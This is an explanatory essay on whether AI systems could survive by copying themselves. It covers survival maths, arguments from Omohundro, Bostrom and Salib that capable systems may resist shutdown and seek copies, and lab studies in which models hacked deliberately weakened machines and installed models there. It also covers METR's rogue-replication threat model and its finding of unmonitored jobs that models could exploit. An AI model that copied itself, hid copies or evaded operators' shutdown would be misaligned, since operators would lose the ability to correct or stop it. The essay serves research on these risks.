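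Let q be the probability that all the copies descending from one copy, including the original, eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the original is either that it disappears, with probability d/(b + d), or that it produces another copy, with probability b/(b + d). If it produces another, there are two lines of copies, and both must die out, which has a probability of q × q. So

q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

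This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is greater than d, the right answer is d/b. Otherwise it is 1, and the line is certain to die out. If there are n copies at the start, all n lines have to die out, so

probability of dying out = (d/b)^n

If b is 5 and d is 4, a single copy has an 80% chance (d/b) of eventually leaving no descendants, even though copies appear faster than they disappear. The chance of dying out falls to 11% with ten initial copies and to about one in 70,000 with fifty. Nearly all the risk comes at the start, when a few unlucky losses can wipe out every copy.

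Even if the two rates are equal, the number of copies stays level only on average. It drifts up and down at random and eventually reaches zero.

The formula also assumes unlimited room for more copies. If only a thousand suitable machines exist, the population can't exceed a thousand and is certain to go extinct eventually. That might take an extremely long time, though, because nearly all the copies would have to fail before anything replaced them.

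Correlated losses are a bigger problem for the formula. Raising d/b to the power n multiplies the chances that each of n separate lines dies out, which is valid only if they die out independently. If one event can destroy every copy, having more copies doesn't reduce the risk from it. With a 1% chance of such an event each year, a population of any size has at most a 37% chance of lasting a century.

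Repeated attacks can eventually wipe out an AI system even if each one spares some copies. Suppose the number of copies grows by 20% in a normal year, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that an attacker exploits a flaw in their shared software and destroys 90% of them. The expected number of copies grows by 9% a year, but the typical population halves about every ten years until nothing is left. In a typical decade, with nine normal years and one attack, a thousand copies would grow to about 5,160 and the attack would leave 516. The average grows only because a few populations avoid attacks for decades.

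The same failure can also cause losses and block restoration, so in the model b can fall almost to zero just when d is high. During AWS's outage in northern Virginia in October 2025, machines that were already running stayed healthy, but for much of the night and the next morning customers could not reliably start new ones. AWS explains that the system for launching machines depended on the database that other systems could not find. Even after engineers had repaired the database, a backlog of work kept the launching system stuck, and they had no established procedure for restarting it. An AI system trying to replace lost copies in that region would have had to wait or go elsewhere.

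### Who does the restoring

In all these calculations, a system can last indefinitely only if restoration is at least as fast as loss, and in the birth-death model it must be slightly faster. The same rates give the same survival odds, whoever or whatever does the restoring. The rate b could describe an AI system that installs itself on new machines, a technician who does the same work from a checklist, or a simple program that starts a new copy whenever one stops.

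Restoration from outside is better than self-replication in one respect, because it can work even when no copies are running. In the birth-death model, copies come only from other copies, so a line that reaches zero cannot recover. An operator who has the weights on an offline disk can still start the system again. Most of the destroyed South Korean systems could be restored in this way, even though nothing was left running.

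A system that must be restored after failures needs to self-replicate only if nobody else will restore it. That is true in Turchin's scenario, where people are trying to destroy the AI or are dead. It would also be true of a system whose developer has gone bankrupt and whose weights nobody else wants. It is false of today's commercial models, because the companies that run them replace failed copies every day and earn money by doing so.

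A defender of the self-replication requirement could reply that relying on an operator only moves the single point of failure. This is a good reply, since one company's bankruptcy or change of mind could end every copy. A 1% yearly chance that the operator deletes everything would limit the chance of surviving ten years to 90.4%, as would any other common-cause failure with that probability. But a second operator with its own copy of the weights would remove this weakness as well as self-replication would, so the reply supports having several parties that can restore the system, and the system itself could be one of them.

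The ability to copy itself also doesn't necessarily protect a system from its operator. If the operator controls all the machines the copies are on, it can delete them too. The copies would have to be somewhere the operator couldn't reach, and they would still need power and working hardware there, which other people would, for now, have to supply.

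## Could a superintelligence survive without copying itself?

A superintelligence could survive for a long time without copying itself if its operators replaced whatever failed, as companies already do for their models. Backups and copies in several regions protect a system from fires, power cuts and regional wars, but not from operators who decide to shut it down. Companies withdraw old models when newer ones do the same work more cheaply, and they could withdraw a superintelligence for the same reason.

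A superintelligence could also run at a single, heavily protected site. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) lists physical hardening, computer security and redundant storage among the ways a system might protect itself. None of these needs a second working copy. A bunker with its own power station would keep running through a grid failure, and a reactor like those in some submarines can go for decades without new fuel. Worn-out chips are a harder problem, because a sealed bunker would need spare machines and something to install them. A fire inside the bunker, a bad software update or a large enough bomb could still disable the system.

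Being useful can protect a system from neglect. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model, its developer would have strong reasons to keep it running, and if the developer went bankrupt, somebody would probably buy the weights. But once a rival did the same work for less, customers would switch, and nobody would have much reason to pay for the old system. Usefulness also doesn't protect a system from people who think it is dangerous, because the abilities that make it useful may be what frightens them.

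Legal rights could protect a superintelligence even after people stopped finding it useful. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib discusses letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring claims against anyone who unreasonably interferes with them. He has in mind systems that pursue their own goals over time, with goals that only partly overlap with ours. His concern is human safety, since he thinks how such systems treat us will depend on how we treat them. But the same rights would also help a system survive without copying itself. It could pay two hosting companies on different continents to make and run the copies, and sue either one for cutting it off. Still, legal rights can't prevent a fire, damages are no use to a system that no longer exists, and a later government could take the rights away.

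Without legal rights, a system might still strike a bargain, such as promising not to copy itself if its operator keeps backups. Each side would need a reason to trust the other. Bostrom suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent could make keeping its promises one of its goals and let others verify this. Verification would require a reliable way to inspect the system's goals. The system may also have to give up part of what it wanted to survive for. Omohundro expects that a defeated system would accept changes to its goals to avoid destruction.

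All of these arrangements except the bunker make the system's survival depend largely on people. Many writers think a capable system would want copies of its own.

### Why a capable system might seek copies anyway

In the best-known argument, Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and make copies of itself. Its designers need not have given it any of these aims. It only has to work out that it can't play chess while it is off.

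A game-playing system that has reason to avoid shutdown also has reason to copy itself. Damage usually happens in one place, so a copy somewhere else would survive and keep playing. Several copies might also win more games than one. Omohundro therefore expects systems to make copies and spread them out, though he adds that a system could instead create "proxy agents", other systems that promote the same goals.

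Bostrom gives a more general version, which he calls instrumental convergence. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can make success more likely if it still exists later, so it has a reason to go on existing even if it places no value on its own survival. This holds for a wide range of goals. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them helps with many of the things they want.

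Bostrom considers preserving the goal to be in a sense more fundamental than preserving the system. If software can duplicate itself exactly, no single running copy need matter much, because another will carry on with the same goal. This makes copies attractive, but a person or a different AI system that shared the goal could also pursue it.

A rough formula shows how strong the reason for copying is. Let S be the system's chance of surviving without making copies, and S′ its chance if it makes them. Let A be the chance that its goal succeeds if it survives, and B the chance if it doesn't. Copying then raises the chance of success by

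(S′ − S) × (A − B)

Suppose copying would raise a system's chance of survival from 50% to 99%, and its goal has a 90% chance of success if the system survives and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Copying then adds 24.5 percentage points to the goal's chance of success. If good operators already give the system a 95% chance of surviving without copies, raising that to 99% adds only 2 points. Copying is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs its downsides.

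Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom as intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and try to formalize them mathematically. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent with random desires would tend to do, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. It isn't obvious what this implies for copying, because an agent that wants to leave less to chance might make backups but might also avoid the risk of breaking into somebody else's computer.

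### Goals that give no reason to copy

The formula gives zero when A equals B, which means that the system's survival makes no difference to its goal. The work may be finished, or somebody else may be able to do it just as well. For example, if a system's only goal is to prove a theorem by Friday, surviving until Saturday does not help it achieve that goal.

A finite goal doesn't always have this result. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never stops. A backup copy would help it go on checking. To stop, the agent has to treat some level of confidence as good enough, or count the resources used by further checks as a loss.

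A system could also be indifferent to shutdown, with a goal under which running and not running are equally good. It would then have no reason to resist being turned off or to prepare for it by making copies.

Scientific American describes a different approach, in which the machine aims only to realise human values and has no wish to protect itself. It starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them from people's choices. If someone reaches for the off switch, that choice is evidence that the machine should stop. By the same reasoning, the machine shouldn't make a secret copy that nobody could turn off, because people could no longer correct the copy's mistakes in this way.

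Some goals would give a superintelligence a reason not to copy itself. One example, from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is the goal of using as few resources as possible, since a second working copy would use more.

Omohundro's theory allows for such exceptions. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defines drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Counteracting them reliably is difficult because developers train today's models by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, so they can't simply write in a goal that stops at 32 paperclips.

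### What copying costs the system

Copying can attract attention, because the owner of the computers may notice the electricity and memory that a large model uses. Take the system that already has a 95% chance of surviving with its operators, and suppose they would delete every copy if they caught it copying itself. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught, and a 99% chance of surviving if it isn't, its overall chance of surviving falls to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Copying improves its chances only if the risk of discovery is below about 4%. A system that expected its operators to delete it next week would lose much less by getting caught.

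Copies also need hardware. If a system needs dozens of accelerators, a second copy needs dozens more, which the first could perhaps have used to think faster or work on more problems at once. For some goals, one copy with twice the hardware would do better than two copies sharing it.

The copies may also come to disagree. Suppose one copy spends a year running a hospital while another defends a bank's computers. If both keep learning, their weights will diverge. Even if the weights stay fixed, the copies will have different records and instructions, so they may reach different conclusions about what to do next. Omohundro expects each copy to keep protecting itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

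Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with no serious rivals might still leave a technology undeveloped if it isn't sure it will remain stable and the technology could threaten it from within. A world government might likewise avoid technology that makes rebellion easier. Copies of the superintelligence that can think and act on their own could be a threat of this kind.

### Would a system fear its own successors?

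Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes a standard argument about the danger to people and applies it to AI systems. If a more capable AI with different goals would threaten humanity, it would also threaten the less capable AI that built it. So a system that can see this danger has a reason not to build an improved successor until it knows how to give the successor its own goals. (Salib says that words like "fear" can be metaphors here, since the argument needs only a system that acts as if it were afraid.)

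Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for their book).

Salib agrees that improvement is useful, but doubts that a system could easily pass on its goals. A system might be able to copy its developers' reward formula, but it may have learned to pursue something else. In his example, developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then uses the same reward to train a better successor, which discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the original system sees this as a waste of metal that should be bent.

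Salib also describes a real experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys, even though half of them were useless.

Salib thinks that recognising this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than controlling the improved version's goals. If he is right, a system at roughly human level would recognise the danger before it could prevent it, and so would not improve itself. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race in which each improves itself because the others might.

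Most of this argument doesn't apply to exact copies. An exact copy needs no new training, so it starts with whatever goals the original learned, and it is no more capable than the original. Salib still sees two dangers in this case. First, large groups often behave in ways their members don't want, as companies and governments do. Second, a system's goal may refer to the system itself. If a system wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends, its copy will want to maximise the metal that the *copy* bends, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because a system learns very little from rewards for paper clips that others make.

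It is less clear that this kind of training leads to self-referential goals. A system that works alone during training earns the same rewards whether its goal is "bend as much metal as I can" or "get as much metal bent as possible." Salib's own examples show that rewards don't determine which of two such goals the system learns.

A dormant copy poses no threat even to a system with a self-referential goal, because the copy uses no metal until somebody starts it. But the copy wouldn't help the system either, because metal that the copy bends later doesn't count towards the original's goal. The system would do better to work on a stronger building to house it.

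A system that cares about a result, no matter who achieves it, has more to gain from copies and can limit the risk, for example by making copies that delete themselves after one task and can't make further copies. A system that expected deletion might accept a copy that would drift away from some of its goals, since otherwise nothing would pursue any of them. Salib's argument gives some systems a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one for exact copies than for improved successors.

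### Selection among AI systems

Systems that copy themselves may become common even if most systems never do. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, of which 999 never copy themselves and one doubles in number every year. After ten years there are 1,024 copies of that one, more than all the others, even though none of the 999 has failed or changed.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a broader argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can occur outside biology wherever systems vary, their copies inherit the differences, and those differences affect how many copies each system leaves. AI systems can meet these conditions because developers build many different models, a copied file keeps the traits of the original, and some models spread much more widely than others. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and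 between militaries to favour AI systems that seek power and put their own interests ahead of ours.

Selection favours systems that leave many copies, whoever makes them. Domesticated wheat can barely scatter its own seed, but it grows on more than 200 million hectares because farmers sow it. Similarly, a model that people install on a million machines will outnumber one that secretly copies itself onto a hundred. While people control most of the hardware, a model may spread more by pleasing customers than by escaping from them.

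The argument is also about which systems become common, so it doesn't imply that the rest disappear. In the example, all 999 systems that never copied themselves are still running after ten years. They are in danger only if the growing population takes hardware or customers they need. This could well happen if hardware is scarce, but an operator who values one of the 999 can keep reserving machines for it.

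Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that selection would act on machinery that can maintain itself and make its own parts. They call their argument "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material the machinery is made of. A part will become more common if its effects on the world help to preserve it or lead to more parts like it, even if no system intends this. Machines can also work in conditions that would kill people, such as extreme heat or very little oxygen. Ellen and Landry therefore expect self-sufficient machinery to end up making the Earth uninhabitable for us, whatever goals it started with. They argue that no control system could prevent this, because a controller can correct only what it can measure and model, whereas selection works through all of the parts' physical effects.

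One reply is that a controller could find and remove parts that are spreading when they shouldn't, without having to predict every effect. It could use several independent safeguards, which would all have to fail at once. Ellen answers that safeguards work well when conditions are stable and engineers know what to guard against, but learning machinery keeps changing in ways its designers didn't foresee. This is a good reason to expect control to be difficult, and perhaps to get harder as the machinery grows, but it doesn't show that control is impossible for every system, however capable.

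A superintelligence could also try to remove the conditions that selection needs, for example by keeping its copies identical. Before starting a copy, a program can calculate a short fingerprint of its weights, typically 256 bits long, and compare it with the original's. The chance that an accidental change leaves the fingerprint the same is practically zero, about 1 in 2^256. A superintelligence with no serious rivals could also delete altered copies and stop anyone from building systems that spread faster.

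Checking fingerprints works best for copies that never need to change. If a copy learns from its work, its weights change and its fingerprint no longer matches, so the superintelligence would have to judge which changes were harmless. If it forbids all changes, every copy keeps the same flaws, and one attack could destroy them all. Allowing the copies to differ makes them less likely to fail together, but it also lets selection act on their differences.

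## How far can today's AI systems copy themselves to other machines?

Today's AI systems can copy themselves to other machines in laboratory tests, where researchers supply suitable hardware and leave the targets weakly protected. The most successful models either had no access to their own weights or were too large for the machines they reached, so they installed a different model. Success rates vary widely, mostly because some tasks are harder than others.

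### Copying with permission

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran some of the earliest tests of the whole process, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models could do few of the steps involved. The Fudan team tested two weaker models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), and told each one to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device".

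Each system started in the folder holding its own code and weights, and could run commands. Its agent program prompted it to note what was missing and to plan three steps ahead, but nobody gave it a procedure or helped it after it started. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five. With so few trials, Llama's result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%.

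In the trials that Pan and colleagues counted, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, so one power cut would have stopped both. Earlier, using compressed models, they had got a system to copy itself between two computers on a local network, but they moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

The failures were often basic. In three trials Llama never worked out what to do. For example, it didn't start a model for the copy to use, or started a dummy program instead. In another trial, a system guessed that two programs were competing for the same connection and shut down the one running its own model, which ended the attempt.

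Pan and colleagues also say that the systems can use replication to avoid shutdown. In their test of this, they added code that detected the shutdown signal and prompted the system to replicate before it stopped. A copy survived, but only because the researchers had arranged for that prompt.

In a broader and somewhat harder test in 2025, Pan and colleagues gave 32 systems ten trials each to copy themselves onto a separate target that they could access but that had only basic software installed. Eleven succeeded. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters, and no system that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, succeeded. Some systems also coped with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space.

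Even so, the targets were only containers on one server, and the systems were well short of operating independently. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* notes that the 2024 systems copied their weights and adapted to errors but did not meet the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### Testing the steps separately

An AI system copying itself without human help would have to find computers, pay for them and keep its copies running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench (2025) to test these abilities separately. It has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights off the developer's servers, starting copies on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods. Many tasks simulate outside services such as payment processors, so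 the models don't deal with real companies.

Each RepliBench task covers only part of the self-replication process. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. The models were good at navigating the websites of companies that rent out computing, but they struggled to get copies onto the machines and keep them there.

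The institute (AISI) explains that the results are more informative when models fail. A model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that can might still fail to combine them.

In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute put success on component tasks at over 60%, up from under 5% two years earlier, but cautioned that models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Suppose replication takes ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. With only one try at each, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. Retries would help a lot, but some mistakes, such as setting off an alarm, can't be undone.

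### Copying onto machines that the system has broken into

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole process in May 2026, including the break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each agent had to find a weakness in another computer, get in, and start a working model there with a copy of its own agent program and instructions. Palisade told the agents to do this and made the targets vulnerable on purpose, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported.

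Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Anthropic's models improved very quickly. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in only about 5% of attempts in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

Palisade had the Claude and GPT agents install Qwen's public weights instead of their own, which their developers keep private. The 81% therefore measures Claude's skill at breaking in and installing a model. With access to its own weights, Claude could presumably use the same skill to copy itself, if it could also find a large enough machine. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, so outsiders can't say how large a machine it would need.

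The Qwen models did copy themselves, though less reliably. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. A newer model with only 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33%, running on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. Palisade also found that a copy could attack another target and copy itself there.

*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes what was said to be the first known demonstration of AI models hacking other machines and copying themselves onto them. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about a system spreading by itself.

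Another team, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, built a prototype worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, the worm runs an open model on the accelerators of the machines it has taken over and uses it to decide how to infect more. The worm doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no company can stop it by closing one. The team tested it only in an isolated network.

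People can usually stop an ordinary worm by fixing the one flaw it exploits. The team says on its research blog, CleverHans, that this wouldn't stop its worm, which looks for different weaknesses on different machines. The worm's copies could still all fail for the same reason, though, because they share a model and any flaws in it.

### Small models on cheap devices

All of these systems needed fairly powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman, who both work at Anthropic, asked whether models could instead spread across cheap household devices, which are often badly protected. They tested parts of the process separately, and the results are easy to overstate.

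In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine unfamiliar hardware types. They included Apple computers, a gaming PC and specialised data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A system that can use many kinds of machine is more independent because it is less exposed to a fault or shortage affecting one of them.

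Zhou and Freeman also ran a larger model on very weak hardware. They split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, or stages of calculation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Every token (a word or piece of a word) had to pass through all 15 boxes. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, would take about 43 minutes.

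Splitting one copy like this makes it more fragile. If only one box holds each pair of layers, losing any of the 15 boxes stops the model. If each box has a 1% chance of being unplugged on a given day, the chance that all 15 stay on is 0.99^15, or 86%, so the copy would fail about one day in seven. To keep running, it would need spare boxes and a way to detect a failure and switch to a spare.

In the remaining test, Zhou and Freeman examined whether an agent could spread across eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud. They left the connections between the devices open, so the agent didn't have to get past any passwords. It had to move from device to device, transfer the files and start a working model on each one. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model in the test could finish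 the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they didn't do so effectively.

GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a hundredth as many parameters, on the devices. If somebody had turned off GLM-5.2's server, only eight copies of this much weaker model would have been left. This wasn't self-replication by Pan and colleagues' definition, because the copies didn't have the same functionality as the original.

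### How serious is the threat?

Zhou and Freeman describe the spreading test as an upper limit on real-world success, because they had made the break-in trivial. They also acknowledge that the models that can manage the whole process are still too big for the devices, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI could take over "the entire internet" within a year or sooner. These tests don't come close to showing that. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against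 treating it as a prediction.

Tom's Hardware objects that, at the speed of the television boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new host and Gemma would take 71 to 150, while a conventional worm can do its work in seconds. It adds that sending files of several gigabytes to every device would create a lot of traffic, which network operators could easily notice.

A network of hijacked devices would also provide only modest computing power. Kimwolf, one such network, infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them television boxes. At 15 devices per copy, a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, which together would do about as much work as 40 H100 GPUs.

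Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent work, even at the fastest setup speed, but the copies would share that work and their number would grow. Zhou and Freeman expect the population to double within days. If each doubling took five days, one copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, or 85 days. Zhou and Freeman add that a compromised device could download the weights from a public site rather than from another device, and that many devices needn't hold the weights at all.

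The 85-day figure does not account for anyone removing copies, and people have removed similar networks before. One was Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices. According to figures cited in La Nouvelle Tribune, 92% of Mirai infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% among customers who received no warning.

These figures can go into the birth-death model, in which copies appear at a rate b and disappear at a rate d. If copies disappear at a steady rate, losing 92% in 14 days under quarantine means d is about 0.18 a day, and losing 74% without quarantine means d is about 0.10. A population that doubles every five days before losses has a b of about 0.14, so it would shrink under quarantine and otherwise double about every 16 days.

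The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were three days, b would be about 0.23 and the population would grow even under quarantine. The Mirai rates may also be wrong for an AI system that reinfects devices or finds new ways in. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that a worm able to improvise troubled him for a similar reason. Still, a slow replicator gives people time to remove copies, and a system can be "hard to shut down" without growing in number.

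### The end-of-2026 projection

Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Small models that spread by copying their own weights might follow soon after. By November, nobody seemed to have reported a small model passing Anthropic's spreading test, so the projection had not yet come true, but its deadline was still several weeks away. According to TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo*, AI worms remain experimental and nobody has observed one in the field.

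At least two small models have replicated end to end, however. The 14-billion-parameter system at Fudan did it once in ten trials, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at Palisade did it in a third of its attempts. Both had much better hardware than a television box, and the Fudan system had permission to use its target.

The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at long tasks in which one early mistake ruins the rest. It could also be better if its developer had trained it specifically for computer administration. Even if a small model passed the test, the test uses simulated devices with no password, and the model would still run very slowly on real ones.

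### Capability against portability

A model that fits on scattered, cheap devices is weak or slow, and the strongest models need large sites, which are fewer and easier to detect. GLM-5.2 would fill the memory of at least 250 television boxes with four gigabytes each, even if all of that memory were free. Generating each token would mean passing data through every box in the chain, and a single failed box would break it. Anthropic's boxes were also on the same local network, whereas boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over slower connections.

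Two million such boxes would supply about 40 H100s' worth of work, only slightly more than the 32 that Hyperstack used for one copy of Kimi K3. Someone has to pay for hardware on that scale. If the system steals the computing instead, the owner loses the use of expensive machines and will probably investigate.

Gaming computers have more computing power than a television box and less than a data centre. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card and runs at a useful speed. Gaming computers are also common and have many different owners. If a small model can replicate reliably, it is more likely to run on these machines than on a smart oven.

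The trade-off is also shifting, as more ability fits into the same memory each year. In Palisade's tests, a newer Qwen model beat another that was more than four times its size. But the largest models are improving too, so a system small enough to run anywhere may still be much weaker than the best systems of its time, including those that defenders use to look for it.

A superintelligence might be very good at installing small models around the world, and if its main site were lost, they could carry on with its goals as the "proxy agents" that Omohundro describes. But its own working copies could run only at sites with enough hardware, unless it could compress itself without losing much of its ability.

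An agent can avoid the trade-off by copying everything except its model. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few small text files and an openly available program that sends requests to a model elsewhere. Copying one takes almost no time or storage, and the copy can use a very strong model. The article argues that such agents could spread like computer viruses and be similarly hard to shut down, though it doesn't consider them a likely threat to human survival. A company whose model they all rely on could still stop them all at once, unless they could switch to another provider or run an open model on their own hardware.

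### Large rogue populations

METR's *Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, considers what could happen if replicating AI systems escaped human control. In this scenario, the systems obtain their own weights, make money through means such as online fraud, and spend it on computing. They spread over many hidden sites so that the authorities can't easily find them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. Money can buy better hardware than a hijacked television box, and people already rent computing and commit fraud remotely.

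The lack of a decisive barrier doesn't make a rogue AI population likely, and METR lowered the priority it gave to this threat. It is reasonable to put other dangers first, because systems able to run a large criminal business and hide from the police could probably do serious harm earlier, while still working inside the company that built them. A rogue population would also have to compete with AI systems that have legal access to far more hardware, and it would lose copies whenever investigators found a site.

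METR has since studied what models could do inside four AI companies. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, it concluded that models at all four now have the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they run without permission to pursue their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. David Rein, who looked for weaknesses at Anthropic, found overly broad permissions and some computing jobs that nobody was monitoring.

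A copy hidden in this way would avoid much of the trade-off between capability and portability, because the weights and hardware large enough to run them would already be at hand. Its use of a few dozen accelerators might go unnoticed among many thousands. But Rein also found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process, so for now they can't cause meaningful damage. A copy on its developer's own machines would also stop if the developer cut their power, even if nobody knew it was there.

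## Are the copies independent if people maintain the power, chips and networks?

Copies at distant sites won't all be hit by the same local fire or power cut, but they all depend on people to fuel the power stations, balance the grid, mend the cables and make the chips. If everyone who does this work stopped, every copy would eventually stop too. The maintenance objection to relying on software replication is that this would be a common-cause failure, which more copies wouldn't prevent.

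*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes failures that hit every site at once from failures that spread because one service depends on another. A world without workers would have both. Every site would lose its staff on the same day, and then a power cut at one site would also stop the pumps that cool its chips.

Some kinds of human work could stop for years before anything failed, but others for only hours. The simplest way to compare them is to imagine, as several writers have, that everyone disappears at once.

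### Electricity

A power grid must constantly match supply to demand. In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants in Texas while people were turning up their heating. Crump (2022) recounts in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* that the state couldn't generate enough electricity, so customers had to lose power to reduce demand to the available supply.

In *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, Una draws on many months in power-plant control rooms to give the most detailed estimate of how long a grid would run without staff. Coal plants are the most fragile, because bulldozers have to push coal onto the conveyors and an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una also considers a slower collapse, in which some staff stay and prepare but fuel deliveries stop.

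| Type of plant | With nobody there | With staff but no fuel deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days, or over six months at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, until pipeline pressure falls | Most plants store little or no gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

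The grid would fail before most of these plants did, because each shutdown makes it harder for the others to balance supply and demand. In the August 2003 blackout, more than 265 power plants stopped within a few hours even though their operators were at work. Una expects that without operators, there would be scattered blackouts within four to six hours, and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24.

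Una calls this a guess, and it is at least two decades old, since Boing Boing's *How long would AC power work after global zombiefication?* (2004) linked to it. Coal then supplied about half of American electricity and now supplies far less, so the exact hours have probably changed. RMI, an energy research organisation, also expects fossil fuel plants to shut down within 24 hours. National Geographic carries the same passage, so it isn't separate confirmation.

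An AI system that controlled the grid's computers might do better by disconnecting every other customer and keeping one dam or reactor running for one data centre. In Una's slower collapse, people keep some plants running for months in a similar way, by splitting the grid into small islands. But the AI system would need access to the plant's controls, which may not be reachable over a network, and it would have to be lucky enough to avoid faults that need repair by hand.

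Some data centres may not need the grid. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares ways of powering AI sites off-grid across the continental United States. Off-grid power appeals to developers because grid connections take so long. A site with its own gas turbines would still depend on a pipeline, unlike one with solar panels and batteries. RMI thinks a well-designed solar and battery system could keep supplying power with little human control.

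### Cooling and networks

If the cooling fails while the power is on, a site can keep running for only minutes. If a rack of accelerators draws 100 kilowatts, has 200 litres of water circulating through it and cannot shed the heat, the water warms by one degree about every eight seconds and by 30 degrees in about four minutes. The chips would then normally shut down to protect themselves, so the copy would stop but the hardware would probably survive.

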